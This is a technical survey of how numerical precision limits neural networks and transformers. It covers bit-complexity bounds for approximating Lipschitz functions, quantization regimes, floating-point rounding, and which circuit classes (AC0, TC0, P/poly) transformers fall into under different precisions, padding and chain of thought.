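*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, on random inputs of −1s and 1s, a constant-depth network with suitably bounded weights and activations is close in mean square to a polynomial whose degree is a power of log n. Parity is the product of all n inputs, and no polynomial of degree below n approximates it better than the constant 0. Such networks therefore fail to approximate parity on average, not only in the worst case.

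These limits depend on the bounds being constant or nearly constant. The rounding bound also limits the Lipschitz constant of the robust sigmoid networks that compute all of TC0, but that constant can grow polynomially with n.

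## How many bits per weight does approximating a continuous function take?

The total number of bits a network must store to approximate the hardest functions of a given smoothness depends only on the accuracy required. The number of bits per weight depends on how many weights share that total. To reach an error of ε, shallow ReLU networks use many weights of about log(1/ε) bits each. The smallest ReLU networks use far fewer weights, but each weight needs about as many bits as there are weights in the network.

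### The total number of bits

Specifying a network that approximates an arbitrary 1-Lipschitz function from [0, 1] to [0, 1] to within 0.01 everywhere takes at least 24 bits. If the interval is divided into 24 equal cells, a function can either stay at 0 in each cell or rise with slope 1 to a peak in the middle and fall back to 0 at the same rate. These choices give 2^24 functions. The peaks have height 1/48, or about 0.0208, so any two of the functions differ by more than 0.02 somewhere, and no network can be within 0.01 of both. Each function therefore needs a different network. *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions* uses a similar family of bumps.

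We can get an upper bound by recording the function's values at 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1, rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.01. From one point to the next, the rounded value rises by 0.01, falls by 0.01 or stays the same. There are 101 possible starting values and three options for each of the 100 moves, so 166 bits are enough. Straight lines between the recorded points are within 0.01 of the function, because rounding and interpolation each contribute an error of at most 0.005.

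Recording each value separately would take seven bits per point, or 707 bits in all. At higher accuracy each value needs more bits, but the change from one point to the next still has only three options. The total number of bits is therefore proportional to 1/ε when recording the changes, like the lower bound, while recording the values separately adds a factor of log(1/ε).

For functions of d variables with smoothness r (roughly, r bounded derivatives), a bump of height ε needs a width of about ε^(1/r). The unit cube has room for about ε^(−d/r) such bumps, and Kolmogorov proved that this is the right order for the number of bits. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, this is 100 bits for d = 1 and r = 1, and 10 bits for d = 1 and r = 2. For four variables it is 10⁸ and 10⁴ bits. (The same growth with dimension made some 1-Lipschitz functions of n variables too hard for any polynomial-size network.)

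### Many coarse weights or few precise ones

*The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk, 2019) shows how different networks divide this total. The table leaves out constant factors and counts only the weights that depend on the function.

| Network | Weights | Bits per weight | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow ReLU | ε^(−d/r) | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
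| Very deep ReLU | ε^(−d/(2r)) | ε^(−d/(2r)) | ε^(−d/(2r)) |
| ReLU and sine | 1 | ε^(−d/r) · log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |

For 1-Lipschitz functions on an interval and an error of 1/10,000, this gives 10,000 weights of 13 bits, 100 weights of 100 bits, or one weight of about 130,000 bits. ReLU networks can also use any number of weights between 100 and 10,000.

The very deep networks divide the cube into coarse patches, each with a fine grid inside it. A single weight stores the function on a whole patch as a list of differences between neighbouring grid points. Bit extraction recovers these differences one after another, so the depth is proportional to the number of digits in a weight. Larger patches would need fewer weights to store the function, but the extra layers needed to read the digits would add more weights than this saves. The bound on the VC dimension of ReLU networks shows that no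 other design can do better by more than a constant factor.

*Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018) shows that if a network has fewer weights than the shallow ones by more than a constant factor, its weights cannot depend continuously on the function it approximates. In the construction above, for instance, a tiny change in the function can push one value past a rounding boundary and change a leading digit of a weight. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk expect gradient-based training to struggle to find such weights.

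A sine neuron lets the network look digits up by repeated halving instead of reading them in order, so depth no longer limits the length of a weight. But the neurons must compute a periodic function exactly, and Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk regard the model as purely theoretical. For sigmoid networks, known VC-dimension bounds allow as few as ε^(−d/(4r)) weights, but nobody knows whether so few can be enough.

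The shallow networks use more bits than necessary by a factor of log(1/ε). One reason is that a network's description has to specify where each neuron's bend lies, even when the bends are evenly spaced and their positions contain no information about the function. *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions* avoids this by measuring the description complexity of formulas rather than networks. Its formulas use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and exponentials, and a loop can generate evenly spaced terms. Each term is a smoothed ReLU, z/(1 + e^(−z/γ)), so the formula is in effect a network with one hidden layer.

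For functions on an interval with Lipschitz constant K, the shortest formula then needs on the order of

K/ε + log(1/ε)

bits in the worst case. The second term is necessary because even a constant function requires writing down a number. Without the loop, the known construction needs an extra factor of about log(K/ε) in the first term, and it is open whether formulas without loops can avoid it.

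### Three regimes of precision

In practice, a network's size and number format are often fixed in advance. In *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks*, Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei (2024) study how well a ReLU network of fixed width W and depth L can approximate the hardest 1-Lipschitz function on an interval. Each weight has b binary digits after the point and an absolute value below 4, so it takes b + 3 bits.

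Three limits apply to such a network:

- It has about W²L weights and so stores about W²Lb bits. By the information bound, its error is at least of order 1/(W²Lb).
- Its VC dimension is at most of order W²L² log(WL), so its error is at least of order 1/(W²L² log(WL)), even with real weights.
- Each layer adds at most b binary places to the numbers it receives. At x = 1, the output is therefore a multiple of 2^(−Lb), and the network misses the constant function ½ · 2^(−Lb) by at least that amount.

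As b grows, the first limit falls in proportion to 1/b, the second stays the same, and the third falls exponentially. Ou and colleagues construct networks that nearly reach whichever limit is largest, so there are three regimes, one for each limit.

| Regime | Binary places b, up to constants | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Under-quantization | below (log W)/L | exponentially small in Lb |
| Proper quantization | from (log W)/L to L log W | of order 1/(W²Lb) |
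| Over-quantization | above L log W | of order 1/(W²L² log W) |

(In the last row, the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant if L is at most polynomial in W.)

For a network of width 1,024 and depth 20, the boundaries are at 0.5 and 200 binary places, ignoring constants. Doubling the precision from 8 to 16 places therefore halves the error, but doubling it from 200 to 400 hardly reduces the error. The first regime exists only if the network is very wide for its depth. At width 2^20 and depth 4, it covers precisions below about five places.

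Networks use their bits efficiently only in the middle regime, where they store at most a constant factor more bits than the information bound requires. For a fixed total number of bits, this regime is larger for deep networks than for wide ones.

Earlier constructions also achieved an error of order 1/(W²L² log W), but their weights grew at least exponentially with depth. Ou and colleagues keep all weights between −1 and 1, which limits how much rounding can change the output. If rounding changes each weight by at most η, the output of such a network changes by at most L(W + 1)^L · η. For width 1,024 and depth 20, the factor multiplying η is about 2^204, so about 204 binary places are enough, plus those needed for the desired accuracy. If weights can be as large as B, the bound gains another factor of B^(L−1). If B grows exponentially with L, the number of places this bound requires grows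 like L² instead of L.

The weights stay small because Ou and colleagues store each string of bits as a number in base 3, using only the digits 0 and 1. As in Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent networks, this leaves gaps between the numbers, so the network can read the first digit without computing a very steep function, however long the string is.

### Turning precise weights into extra layers

A network with precise weights can be converted into a deeper one that computes exactly the same function with coarse weights. Take a neuron that multiplies a non-negative input x by 45/64, which is 0.101101 in binary, and suppose that weights may have only two binary places. We split the digits into the pairs 10, 11 and 01 and write

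45/64 = 2/4 + ¼ · (3/4 + ¼ · 1/4).

Three layers can evaluate this from the inside out:

1. The first computes t₁ = ¼x.
2. The second computes t₂ = ¾x + ¼t₁, which is 13x/16.
3. The third computes t₃ = ½x + ¼t₂, which is 45x/64.

Every weight is now a multiple of ¼. The layers also have to pass x along, which takes a weight of 1. In a full network, all the weights of a layer go through these steps together.

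The ReLUs between the new layers have no effect as long as the values they receive are non-negative. Ou and colleagues therefore treat the positive and negative parts of the weights separately and subtract the results at the end. The inputs are non-negative because they come from the previous layer's ReLUs. At the start of the network, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) replace x. The same method works for weights with many digits before the binary point, with repeated multiplication by a power of two instead of a fraction.

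In general, cutting the number of digits per weight by a factor of k increases the depth from L to (k + 2)L and the width from W to at most 16W. The total number of bits grows by at most a constant factor, but that factor is large. For example, going from 64 binary places per weight to 8 makes the network ten times as deep and up to 16 times as wide, so the total number of bits can grow by a factor of about 320.

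This exchange also explains the error in the middle regime. A network of width W and depth ℓ whose weights have ℓ log W places has an error of order 1/(W²ℓ² log W). Reducing the precision to b places multiplies the depth by about (ℓ log W)/b, so the new depth L is about (ℓ² log W)/b. In terms of L and b, the error is therefore of order 1/(W²Lb).

### Rounding an existing network

Ou and colleagues choose their networks so that rounding does little harm. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, in *Approximation speed of quantized vs. unquantized ReLU neural networks and beyond*, instead ask what happens if we round the weights of any given ReLU network. They measure the average error over the unit cube rather than the largest. If the matrix of weights in each layer has norm at most R (it stretches vectors by at most a factor of R, where R ≥ 1), changing every weight by at most η changes the output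 by at most a constant times

W · L² · R^(L−1) · η.

For some networks the change is at least of order L · R^(L−1) · η, so a better proof could not remove the exponential growth with depth.

Suppose the networks have M non-zero weights, depth of order log M and weights at most polynomial in M. Then R^(L−1) is at most 2^(O(log² M)), so O(log² M) bits per weight are enough to offset it. Gonon and colleagues show that if the original networks' error falls like a power of 1/M, the rounded networks' error falls at the same rate. For a million weights, log² M is about 400, far more than the 16 or 32 bits of common number formats, but the bound holds even for the most sensitive networks.

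These networks store only about M log² M bits, so by the information bound, their error on functions of smoothness r can't fall faster than about M^(−r/d), even if their weights aren't rounded. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) proves the corresponding limit for networks whose depth is a power of log M. Precision can therefore replace a substantial share of the weights only if the depth grows much faster, as a power of M.

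### A thousand bits in one weight

If we can choose the activation function freely, a single weight can hold almost all the information without increasing the total number of bits. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (Cheng, Wang and Wang, 2026) shows that d + 1 hidden neurons are enough to approximate every continuous function of d ≥ 2 variables to any accuracy.

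The d neurons in the first hidden layer round the input's coordinates down to a grid, and their weighted sum is the number of the grid cell that contains the input. The last hidden neuron adds this cell number to a long stored integer, and its activation at that sum gives the function's value. This works because the graph of the activation lists the digits of every integer in every base. For example, one stretch of the graph has the heights 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, and so on up to 2, 2, which are the digits of the two-digit numbers in base 3. The stored integer selects a number from the list, and the cell number selects one of its digits.

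Storing every value separately again introduces an extra factor of log(1/ε), so Cheng and colleagues store differences, as in the one-dimensional example. They connect each cell to a neighbour closer to the origin, forming a tree, and record how the rounded value changes along each connection. Each change lies between −2 and 2, so one base-5 digit can store it. A modified activation adds up the changes along the path from the origin to the chosen cell.

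Suppose a function of two variables is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most the larger of the changes in its two inputs. For an error of 0.1, the grid has 441 cells. The integer has about 3,900 bits if it stores the values separately and 1,030 if it stores their differences. With differences, the network's total number of bits is optimal up to a constant factor.

No network with d hidden neurons can approximate every continuous function of d inputs, whatever its depth. If the first layer has fewer than d neurons, the input can change in some direction without affecting the output. If all d neurons are in the first layer, the output is a sum of d functions that each depend on only one weighted sum of the inputs, and some continuous functions cannot be approximated by such sums.

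The network needs so few neurons mostly because each evaluation of the activation decodes the whole integer. Cheng and colleagues also give a simpler activation, which rounds a positive argument down and maps a negative argument t to 2^t − 1. With it, the network needs d + 3 neurons, and the total number of bits is within a factor of log(1/ε) of the optimum.

### Functions that are easy to compute

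The information bound applies to the hardest functions of a given smoothness, but the functions people write down are usually much easier to approximate. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, compare √x with a typical path of Brownian motion, the jagged curve of a randomly moving particle. Classical theory treats the two as about equally smooth and gives both a bound of order ε^(−2) neurons. But √x can be computed by a short procedure, and a network that follows it needs only O(1/ε) neurons.

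*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) applies this idea at finite precision. Suppose an algorithm takes n binary digits of each input and computes m digits of f(x) in time polynomial in n + m. For each n and m, a Boolean circuit of polynomial size computes the same digits. Replacing each gate with a small group of neurons gives a network of polynomial size with an error of at most 2^(−m). If f has Lipschitz constant K, ignoring the later digits of the input adds an error of at most K · 2^(−n).

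For example, sin x is 1-Lipschitz and easy to compute. A network that takes 31 binary digits of x and outputs 31 binary digits of sin x has an error of at most 2^(−30), and its size is polynomial in the total number of digits, 62. Its weights can also be short, since ReLU neurons can act as NOR gates. Only the output neuron needs longer weights, for the place values of the digits. At the same accuracy, the hardest 1-Lipschitz functions take on the order of 2^30 bits, or about a billion.

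Poggio assumes that the network receives the digits of x rather than x itself. A ReLU network that receives x as a real number has to extract the digits first, which it can't do correctly for every x. The network's depth is also polynomial in n + m, so the theorem doesn't show what constant-depth networks can do.

Kratsios and colleagues convert circuits into neural networks. The circuits work directly with real numbers, using operations such as addition, multiplication, division, roots and maxima. If a circuit computes a function to within ε, the network computes it to within 2ε, and the network's depth, width and number of parameters depend on those of the circuit. The theorem gives the number of parameters but not the number of bits they need.

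One of their examples is finding the shortest distances between all pairs of k points in a road network. Approximating these distances using only the fact that they are a Lipschitz function of the road lengths could take about ε^(−ck²) parameters for some constant c > 0. The standard algorithm takes about k³ steps, each of which checks whether a detour through a third point is shorter. For fixed k, a network that follows this algorithm needs O(log(1/ε)) parameters. With ReLU, the number of parameters doesn't depend on ε, because one neuron can compute the minimum of two numbers exactly, as it could the maximum. About k³ such steps, with weights of 1 and −1, therefore give the exact distances.

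### When every operation is rounded

So far, only the weights have had limited precision, and the arithmetic has been exact. Computers also round the result of each operation. With floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, this rounding can replace the activation function.

Rounding can make two linear neurons compute a step. In a format with three significant decimal digits, let two neurons have identity activations, with the first adding 100 to its input and the second subtracting 100. In exact arithmetic they return the input unchanged. But between 100 and 999 the format contains only whole numbers, so an input of 0.4 becomes 100.4, which rounds to 100, and the output is 0. An input of 0.6 becomes 100.6, which rounds to 101, and the output is 1.

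The step turns weighted sums of bits into logic gates:

| Bits x, y | 0.3x + 0.3y | After the step (AND) | 0.6x + 0.6y | After the step (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |

Since 1 − x computes NOT, networks without activation functions can compute every Boolean function in this format. In the common 32-bit format, which has 24 significant bits, 2^23 can replace 100. Rounding therefore makes linear networks more powerful, although it reduced the power of networks with squaring neurons to P/poly.

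Geonho Hwang, Yeachan Park, Sejun Park and colleagues have studied networks that round every operation. In 2024 they proved that floating-point networks with ReLU or threshold activations can approximate every continuous function about as closely as the format allows, including in standard 32-bit arithmetic. In 2025 they proved that floating-point networks can exactly match the correctly rounded values of a target function. It follows that anything computed by a floating-point program that always halts can also be computed by a program that only adds and multiplies floating-point numbers, without loops or branches.

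Fixed-point numbers are evenly spaced, such as the multiples of 1/256 in some range. Adding two of them is exact unless the result leaves the range, so rounding comes mainly from multiplication. The same researchers gave conditions on the activation under which networks using this arithmetic can approximate every continuous function. ReLU, the sigmoid and other common activations meet these conditions, and weights of 1 and −1 are enough.

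These theorems differ from the classical ones because a number format contains only finitely many numbers. A function of one 16-bit number can be written as a table with 65,536 entries of 16 bits each, or about a million bits. If the network's wiring is fixed, some of these functions therefore need at least 65,536 16-bit weights. Some functions of two such numbers need at least about 4.3 billion.

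The order of additions affects the result too. If each sum is rounded to three significant digits, (0.4 + 0.4) + 100 is 101, but 0.4 + (0.4 + 100) is 100. The weights alone therefore don't determine what a floating-point network computes, and a theorem about such networks has to specify the order in which each neuron adds its inputs.

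## Which circuit classes contain transformers at each precision?

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, reads a sequence of n symbols (tokens) and keeps a vector of numbers for each position. Each layer has an attention part, which gives each position a weighted average of vectors from other positions, and a small feedforward network, which processes each vector separately. The same transformer can read sequences of different lengths, so n is the input size. At constant depth, precision matters mainly because it limits how well the transformer can average over n positions.

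To compute attention, position i gives every position j a score sᵢⱼ, the inner product of two vectors derived from i and j. With vⱼ a third vector derived from position j, the output is

(e^(sᵢ₁)v₁ + … + e^(sᵢₙ)vₙ) / (e^(sᵢ₁) + … + e^(sᵢₙ)).

If all the attention scores are equal, attention outputs the average of the values. For n bits of which s are ones, the average is s/n, and comparing it with 1/2 computes majority. But flipping one bit changes s/n by only 1/n, so the transformer has to store s/n to about log₂ n bits.

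Precision here usually means the number of bits used for every value the transformer computes, not only for its weights. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) distinguishes fixed, logarithmic, polynomial and unlimited precision.

### Adding n short numbers

Two layers of majority gates can add n numbers of O(log n) bits each. The total S is at most polynomial in n, so the first layer can have a gate for every possible threshold k, which outputs 1 if S ≥ k. The weights of these gates are the place values of the input bits, which are also polynomial. The binary digit of S worth 2^i is then

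[S ≥ 2^i] − [S ≥ 2·2^i] + [S ≥ 3·2^i] − …,

the same alternating sum as in the parity network. For 3 + 2 + 3 + 1, where two-bit numbers limit the total to 12, the circuit finds:

| Digit worth | Thresholds | Thresholds reached | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4, 8, 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, …, 12 | 9 | 1 |

The result is 1001, or nine. Adding a thousand ten-bit numbers this way takes about a million gates.

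The rest of a layer is easier. When numbers have O(log n) bits, AND and OR gates can look up any product, quotient or exponential in a table with polynomially many entries. A constant number of layers therefore takes constant depth. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that transformers with logarithmic precision compute only functions in TC0. (In floating-point formats the exact sums can be polynomially long, but threshold circuits of constant depth can add those numbers too.)

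Their circuits are also uniform, meaning that a simple algorithm can construct the circuit for each n. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) strengthened this to DLOGTIME-uniform TC0, in which an algorithm can determine any given detail of the n-th circuit's wiring in O(log n) time.

### More than logarithmic precision

In *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, Chiang (2024) proved that transformers with polynomially many bits per number are still in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. A number whose exponent has polynomially many bits can have exponentially many digits, so a polynomial-size circuit can't write out a sum in full. Chiang instead groups the numbers into blocks with similar exponents and adds each block exactly. The largest block total almost always determines the rounded result.

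The exception is a total exactly halfway between two representable numbers. With three significant digits, for example, 1,005 is halfway between 1,000 and 1,010. If the other blocks add up to 10^(−50), the result is 1,010, and if they add up to −10^(−50), it is 1,000. The only other information the circuit needs is therefore the sign of the second-largest block.

Chiang places two kinds of transformer in TC0 without limiting their precision. The first uses average-hard attention, in which a position averages only over the positions with the highest score, and has rational weights and no layer normalisation (a rescaling step). Each layer multiplies the length of the numbers by about n, so at constant depth exact arithmetic needs only polynomially many bits. The second uses exact softmax attention, the ordinary kind with exponentials, and its output must stay at least 2^(−poly(n)) away from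 the cut. As with sigmoid networks, only outputs closer to the cut could take such a transformer outside TC0.

So if TC^0 and NC^1 differ, these transformers can check that a formula's brackets match, but none can evaluate formulas such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) at every length, because evaluating them is as hard as any problem in NC^1.

*VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) finds that transformers with real-valued arithmetic can make only limited use of their infinite precision. Its theorems don't cover rounding, which can add computational power, as it did for networks without activation functions. The paper argues that transformers used in practice don't exploit rounding this way, since they usually keep most of their accuracy after conversion to a lower-precision format.

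### Losing count

The TC0 proofs by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Chiang assume that the transformer adds all n numbers exactly and rounds once at the end. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, object that computers round after each addition. With a constant number of bits, this rounding eventually stops a running total from growing. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has eight significant bits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. A running total of ones therefore stops at 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. In the 32-bit format, it stops at 16,777,216. Hardware can postpone the problem by keeping the running total in a longer format.

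Li and colleagues prove that constant-depth transformers that round this way with constant precision compute only functions in AC0, even if the vectors have polynomially many entries. They treat the running total as the state of a finite automaton. Rounded addition preserves order, so if x ≥ x′, then x + y is at least x′ + y after rounding. If adding a list of numbers to x gives at least x, then adding the list again gives at least the first result, and so on. When the same list is added repeatedly, the total either only rises or only falls until it stops changing, so it can never cycle.

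An automaton that computes parity has to cycle, because each 1 switches it between two states. By a classical theorem, AC0 circuits can simulate any automaton without such cycles. The argument would fail if overflow wrapped around, because a one-bit counter that goes 0, 1, 0, 1 computes parity.

The depth of these circuits depends on the number of states, so the proof doesn't extend to logarithmic precision. Li and colleagues use a different argument to place fixed-point transformers in TC0 but leave the floating-point case open.

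| Precision | Rounding of sums | Constant-depth transformers are in |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | after each addition | AC0 |
| O(log n), fixed-point | after each addition | TC0 |
| O(log n), floating-point | after each addition | left open by Li and colleagues |
| O(log n) or polynomial | once, at the end | uniform TC0 |

If the vectors can have polynomially many entries, the first two containments are equalities. This is consistent with the equivalence for feedforward networks, where weights of 1 and one-bit outputs are enough for all of TC0, because a threshold gate adds its inputs exactly, however few bits it outputs, while these transformers round the sum itself.

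A different model uses constant precision and rounds only once, at the end. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay showed in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) that a logic with counting can describe everything such transformers compute. This logic is weaker than uniform TC0 because it can't define the set of strings with some number of 0s followed by equally many 1s.

### Fixed precision and temporal logic

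AC0 is a loose upper bound for a transformer that uses the same weights at every input length. Li and Cotterell (2025) show in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* that fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings, in which each position attends only to earlier ones, recognise exactly the languages definable in a simple temporal logic. The logic's only operator besides AND, OR and NOT is "at some earlier position". It can express, for example, that a string contains an a, later a b, and later still a c. The corresponding automata never return to a state they have left.

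Even checking whether some earlier position has a given property is hard at fixed precision. If too many earlier positions have it, each one's attention weight rounds to zero, and the transformer misses them all. Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer. Suppose attention works only when exactly one earlier position has the property.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
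| Has the property | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First layer finds an earlier one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of the above | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer finds an earlier 1 in the row above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either layer finds one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first layer fails at positions 4 and 5. But few positions can have a 1 in the third row, however long the string is, so the second layer can always find them.

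Li and Cotterell also trained such transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. In the best of 15 runs, the transformers were always right about how a string begins, a property the logic can express. They reached only 64.8% accuracy on how a string ends and 52.1% on parity, neither of which the logic can express. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reached 100% on every task.

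This matches the theory, but limited precision is probably not the cause. The transformers used 32-bit numbers, and the strings were short enough for attention to cover every position without the attention weights rounding to zero. The failures may come from training rather than from a limit on what the networks can represent.

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) gives similar exact descriptions for attention that sees only the most recent positions and for mixtures of the two kinds.

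### Filler symbols and extra layers

A transformer with short vectors may be too small to compute everything in its circuit class. Attention compares about n² pairs of positions per layer, while TC0 circuits can have any polynomial number of gates. Appending meaningless filler symbols, such as dots, to the input lets the transformer do more computation. London and Kanade proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) that with polynomially many filler symbols, transformers with logarithmic precision can compute everything in log-space uniform TC0. Each filler symbol can act as a gate. Information attached to its position identifies the gate's inputs, and attention averages their values.

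Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that, with enough filler, transformers with constant precision compute exactly AC0 and those with logarithmic precision compute exactly TC0. This holds for both softmax and average-hard attention. The only condition is that each vector has at least on the order of log n bits in total, so that the transformer can tell positions apart. For a million positions, twenty one-bit entries or a single 20-bit number would be enough, but only the longer numbers let the transformer count. Precision beyond O(log n) adds no computational power. In these constructions, only the activations need precision that grows with n, so the weights can stay short.

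Depth that grows with n enlarges the class. Svete and colleagues study transformers that repeat the same block of layers on the order of log^d n times, for d ≥ 1. With filler symbols, these transformers compute exactly the functions in uniform AC^d at constant precision and in uniform TC^d at logarithmic precision. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved the second result for average-hard attention in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025). To simulate a circuit, the transformer uses each pass through the block to evaluate the gates whose inputs have already been computed. With about log n passes, a transformer can also decide whether a path connects two points in a graph, using the same repeated doubling that put this problem in AC^1.

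### Writing down intermediate steps

Language models can also write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. Li and colleagues prove that a constant-depth transformer with constant precision and vectors of length O(log n) can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing on the order of T tokens.

For example, a circuit might compute x₃ = NOT x₁ and then x₄ = x₂ AND x₃. On the input 01, the transformer looks up x₁ and writes 1 for x₃. It then looks up x₂ and x₃ and writes 1 for x₄, which is the answer. Each token's position determines which gate to evaluate next and where to find its inputs.

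With polynomially many chain-of-thought steps, these transformers compute exactly the functions in P/poly. With the same number of filler symbols instead, they stay in AC0, because fillers add gates that work in parallel but don't carry results back to the first layer, as written tokens do.

A logarithmic number of chain-of-thought steps doesn't raise the upper bounds. If a transformer writes log₂ n bits, there are only n possible texts, and a circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. For transformers with the same weights at every length, Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that computations with logarithmically many steps stay within logarithmic memory, while linearly many steps add power.

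*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a transformer construction that uses written steps to handle computations of up to t steps. O(log log log t) exponent bits are enough for its activations, provided the attention weights are exact.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to compose permutations of five objects, the problem that TC0 circuits probably can't solve. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing. With the partial products written out, the transformers learned the task well.

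### Arithmetic in different number formats

*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies the containments to arithmetic. Multiplying two n-digit numbers, or adding a growing list of numbers, is at least as hard as majority and therefore outside AC0. Constant-precision transformers of fixed depth need more than polynomial size for either task. With logarithmic precision, a width that doesn't depend on n is enough for adding the list, and a width of O(n²) is enough for multiplication.

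To test this, Feng and colleagues trained transformers with three and five layers and vectors of length 256, in 32-bit arithmetic and in bfloat16. They trained each model on 51.2 million examples. On sums of two 32-digit decimal numbers, accuracy was 99.2% with 32 bits and 94.1% with bfloat16. On sums of three binary numbers, 32-bit accuracy stayed near 100%, while bfloat16 accuracy fell steeply as the numbers grew from 7 to 10 digits. On products of binary numbers, bfloat16 accuracy had dropped sharply by the time the numbers reached 13 digits.

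Feng and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, in bfloat16 and with 4-bit weights. They told the model to answer without intermediate steps. The 4-bit weights reduced accuracy on every task, by nearly 20% for longer sums of three numbers, and fine-tuning didn't always make up for the loss. GPT-4o, a larger model they included for reference, got 76.6% of three-digit products right but only 4.1% of five-digit ones.

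These results show that precision matters in practice, but they are weak evidence for the theorem. Adding three numbers is in AC0, because a circuit can replace them with two numbers that have the same total and then add those. A constant-precision transformer of polynomial size can therefore add three numbers of any length, so the theorem doesn't explain why bfloat16 failed at ten digits. Low precision may have made training harder. In the Llama test, the conversion lowered the precision of only the weights, but the theorem limits the precision of every number in the computation.

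### A given model at ordinary lengths

The containments describe what happens as n grows while depth stays fixed. They rule out very little for one model with a maximum input length, since a lookup table can replace any single circuit. It also isn't clear which row of the table applies to such a model. Feng and colleagues count 32 bits as logarithmic precision, because log₂ of 100,000 tokens is about 17, and count 4 and 8 bits as constant, so a 16-bit format could be either.

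Similarly, a fixed depth can be enough for inputs up to a given length, even if TC^0 and NC^1 differ and no fixed depth is enough for every n. Composing a million permutations in pairs takes 20 rounds, so if each round took two layers, a transformer with 40 layers could do it.

Communication arguments can give limits for a specific model. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) uses one to bound the precision, p bits, that a one-layer transformer needs to decide whether two m-bit strings are equal. Suppose one person knows the first string and another knows the second. Attention computes a numerator and a denominator, and the first person can send her share of each in p bits. Testing equality takes about m bits of communication, so 2p must be at least m if the attention averages single numbers. The bound is exact for one way of presenting the strings, where p bits are enough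 for strings of length 2p − 1 but p − 1 bits are not. For example, comparing 15-bit strings this way requires 8 bits of precision.

Chakrabarti and colleagues also trained slightly larger one-layer transformers in 32-bit arithmetic and then rounded them to shorter fixed-point formats. The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Bits | Longest strings the bound allows | Accuracy, m = 15 | Accuracy, m = 100 |
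|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 120 | 99.99% | 95.0% |
| 8 | 80 | 100% | 94.2% |
| 6 | 60 | 86.5% | 71.2% |
| 4 | 40 | 72.4% | 58.7% |

The transformers were less accurate at lower precision, but the drop did not come where the bound would suggest. With 8 bits of precision, they did well on 100-bit strings, although the bound rules out a perfect score at that length. They did badly on 15-bit strings with 4 bits, even though the bound allows a perfect score there. Accuracy varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 21 percentage points.

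Extending such bounds to several layers is difficult. Chakrabarti and colleagues know of only one unconditional lower bound for multi-layer transformers, by Chen, Peng and Wu (2025), and it assumes each position attends only to earlier ones. Without that restriction, the obstacle is again circuit complexity. According to *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, transformers of depth 6L can simulate any circuit of depth L whose gates depend only on how many of their inputs are 1. For such circuits of depth three or more, nobody has proved that any function needs more than linearly many wires.
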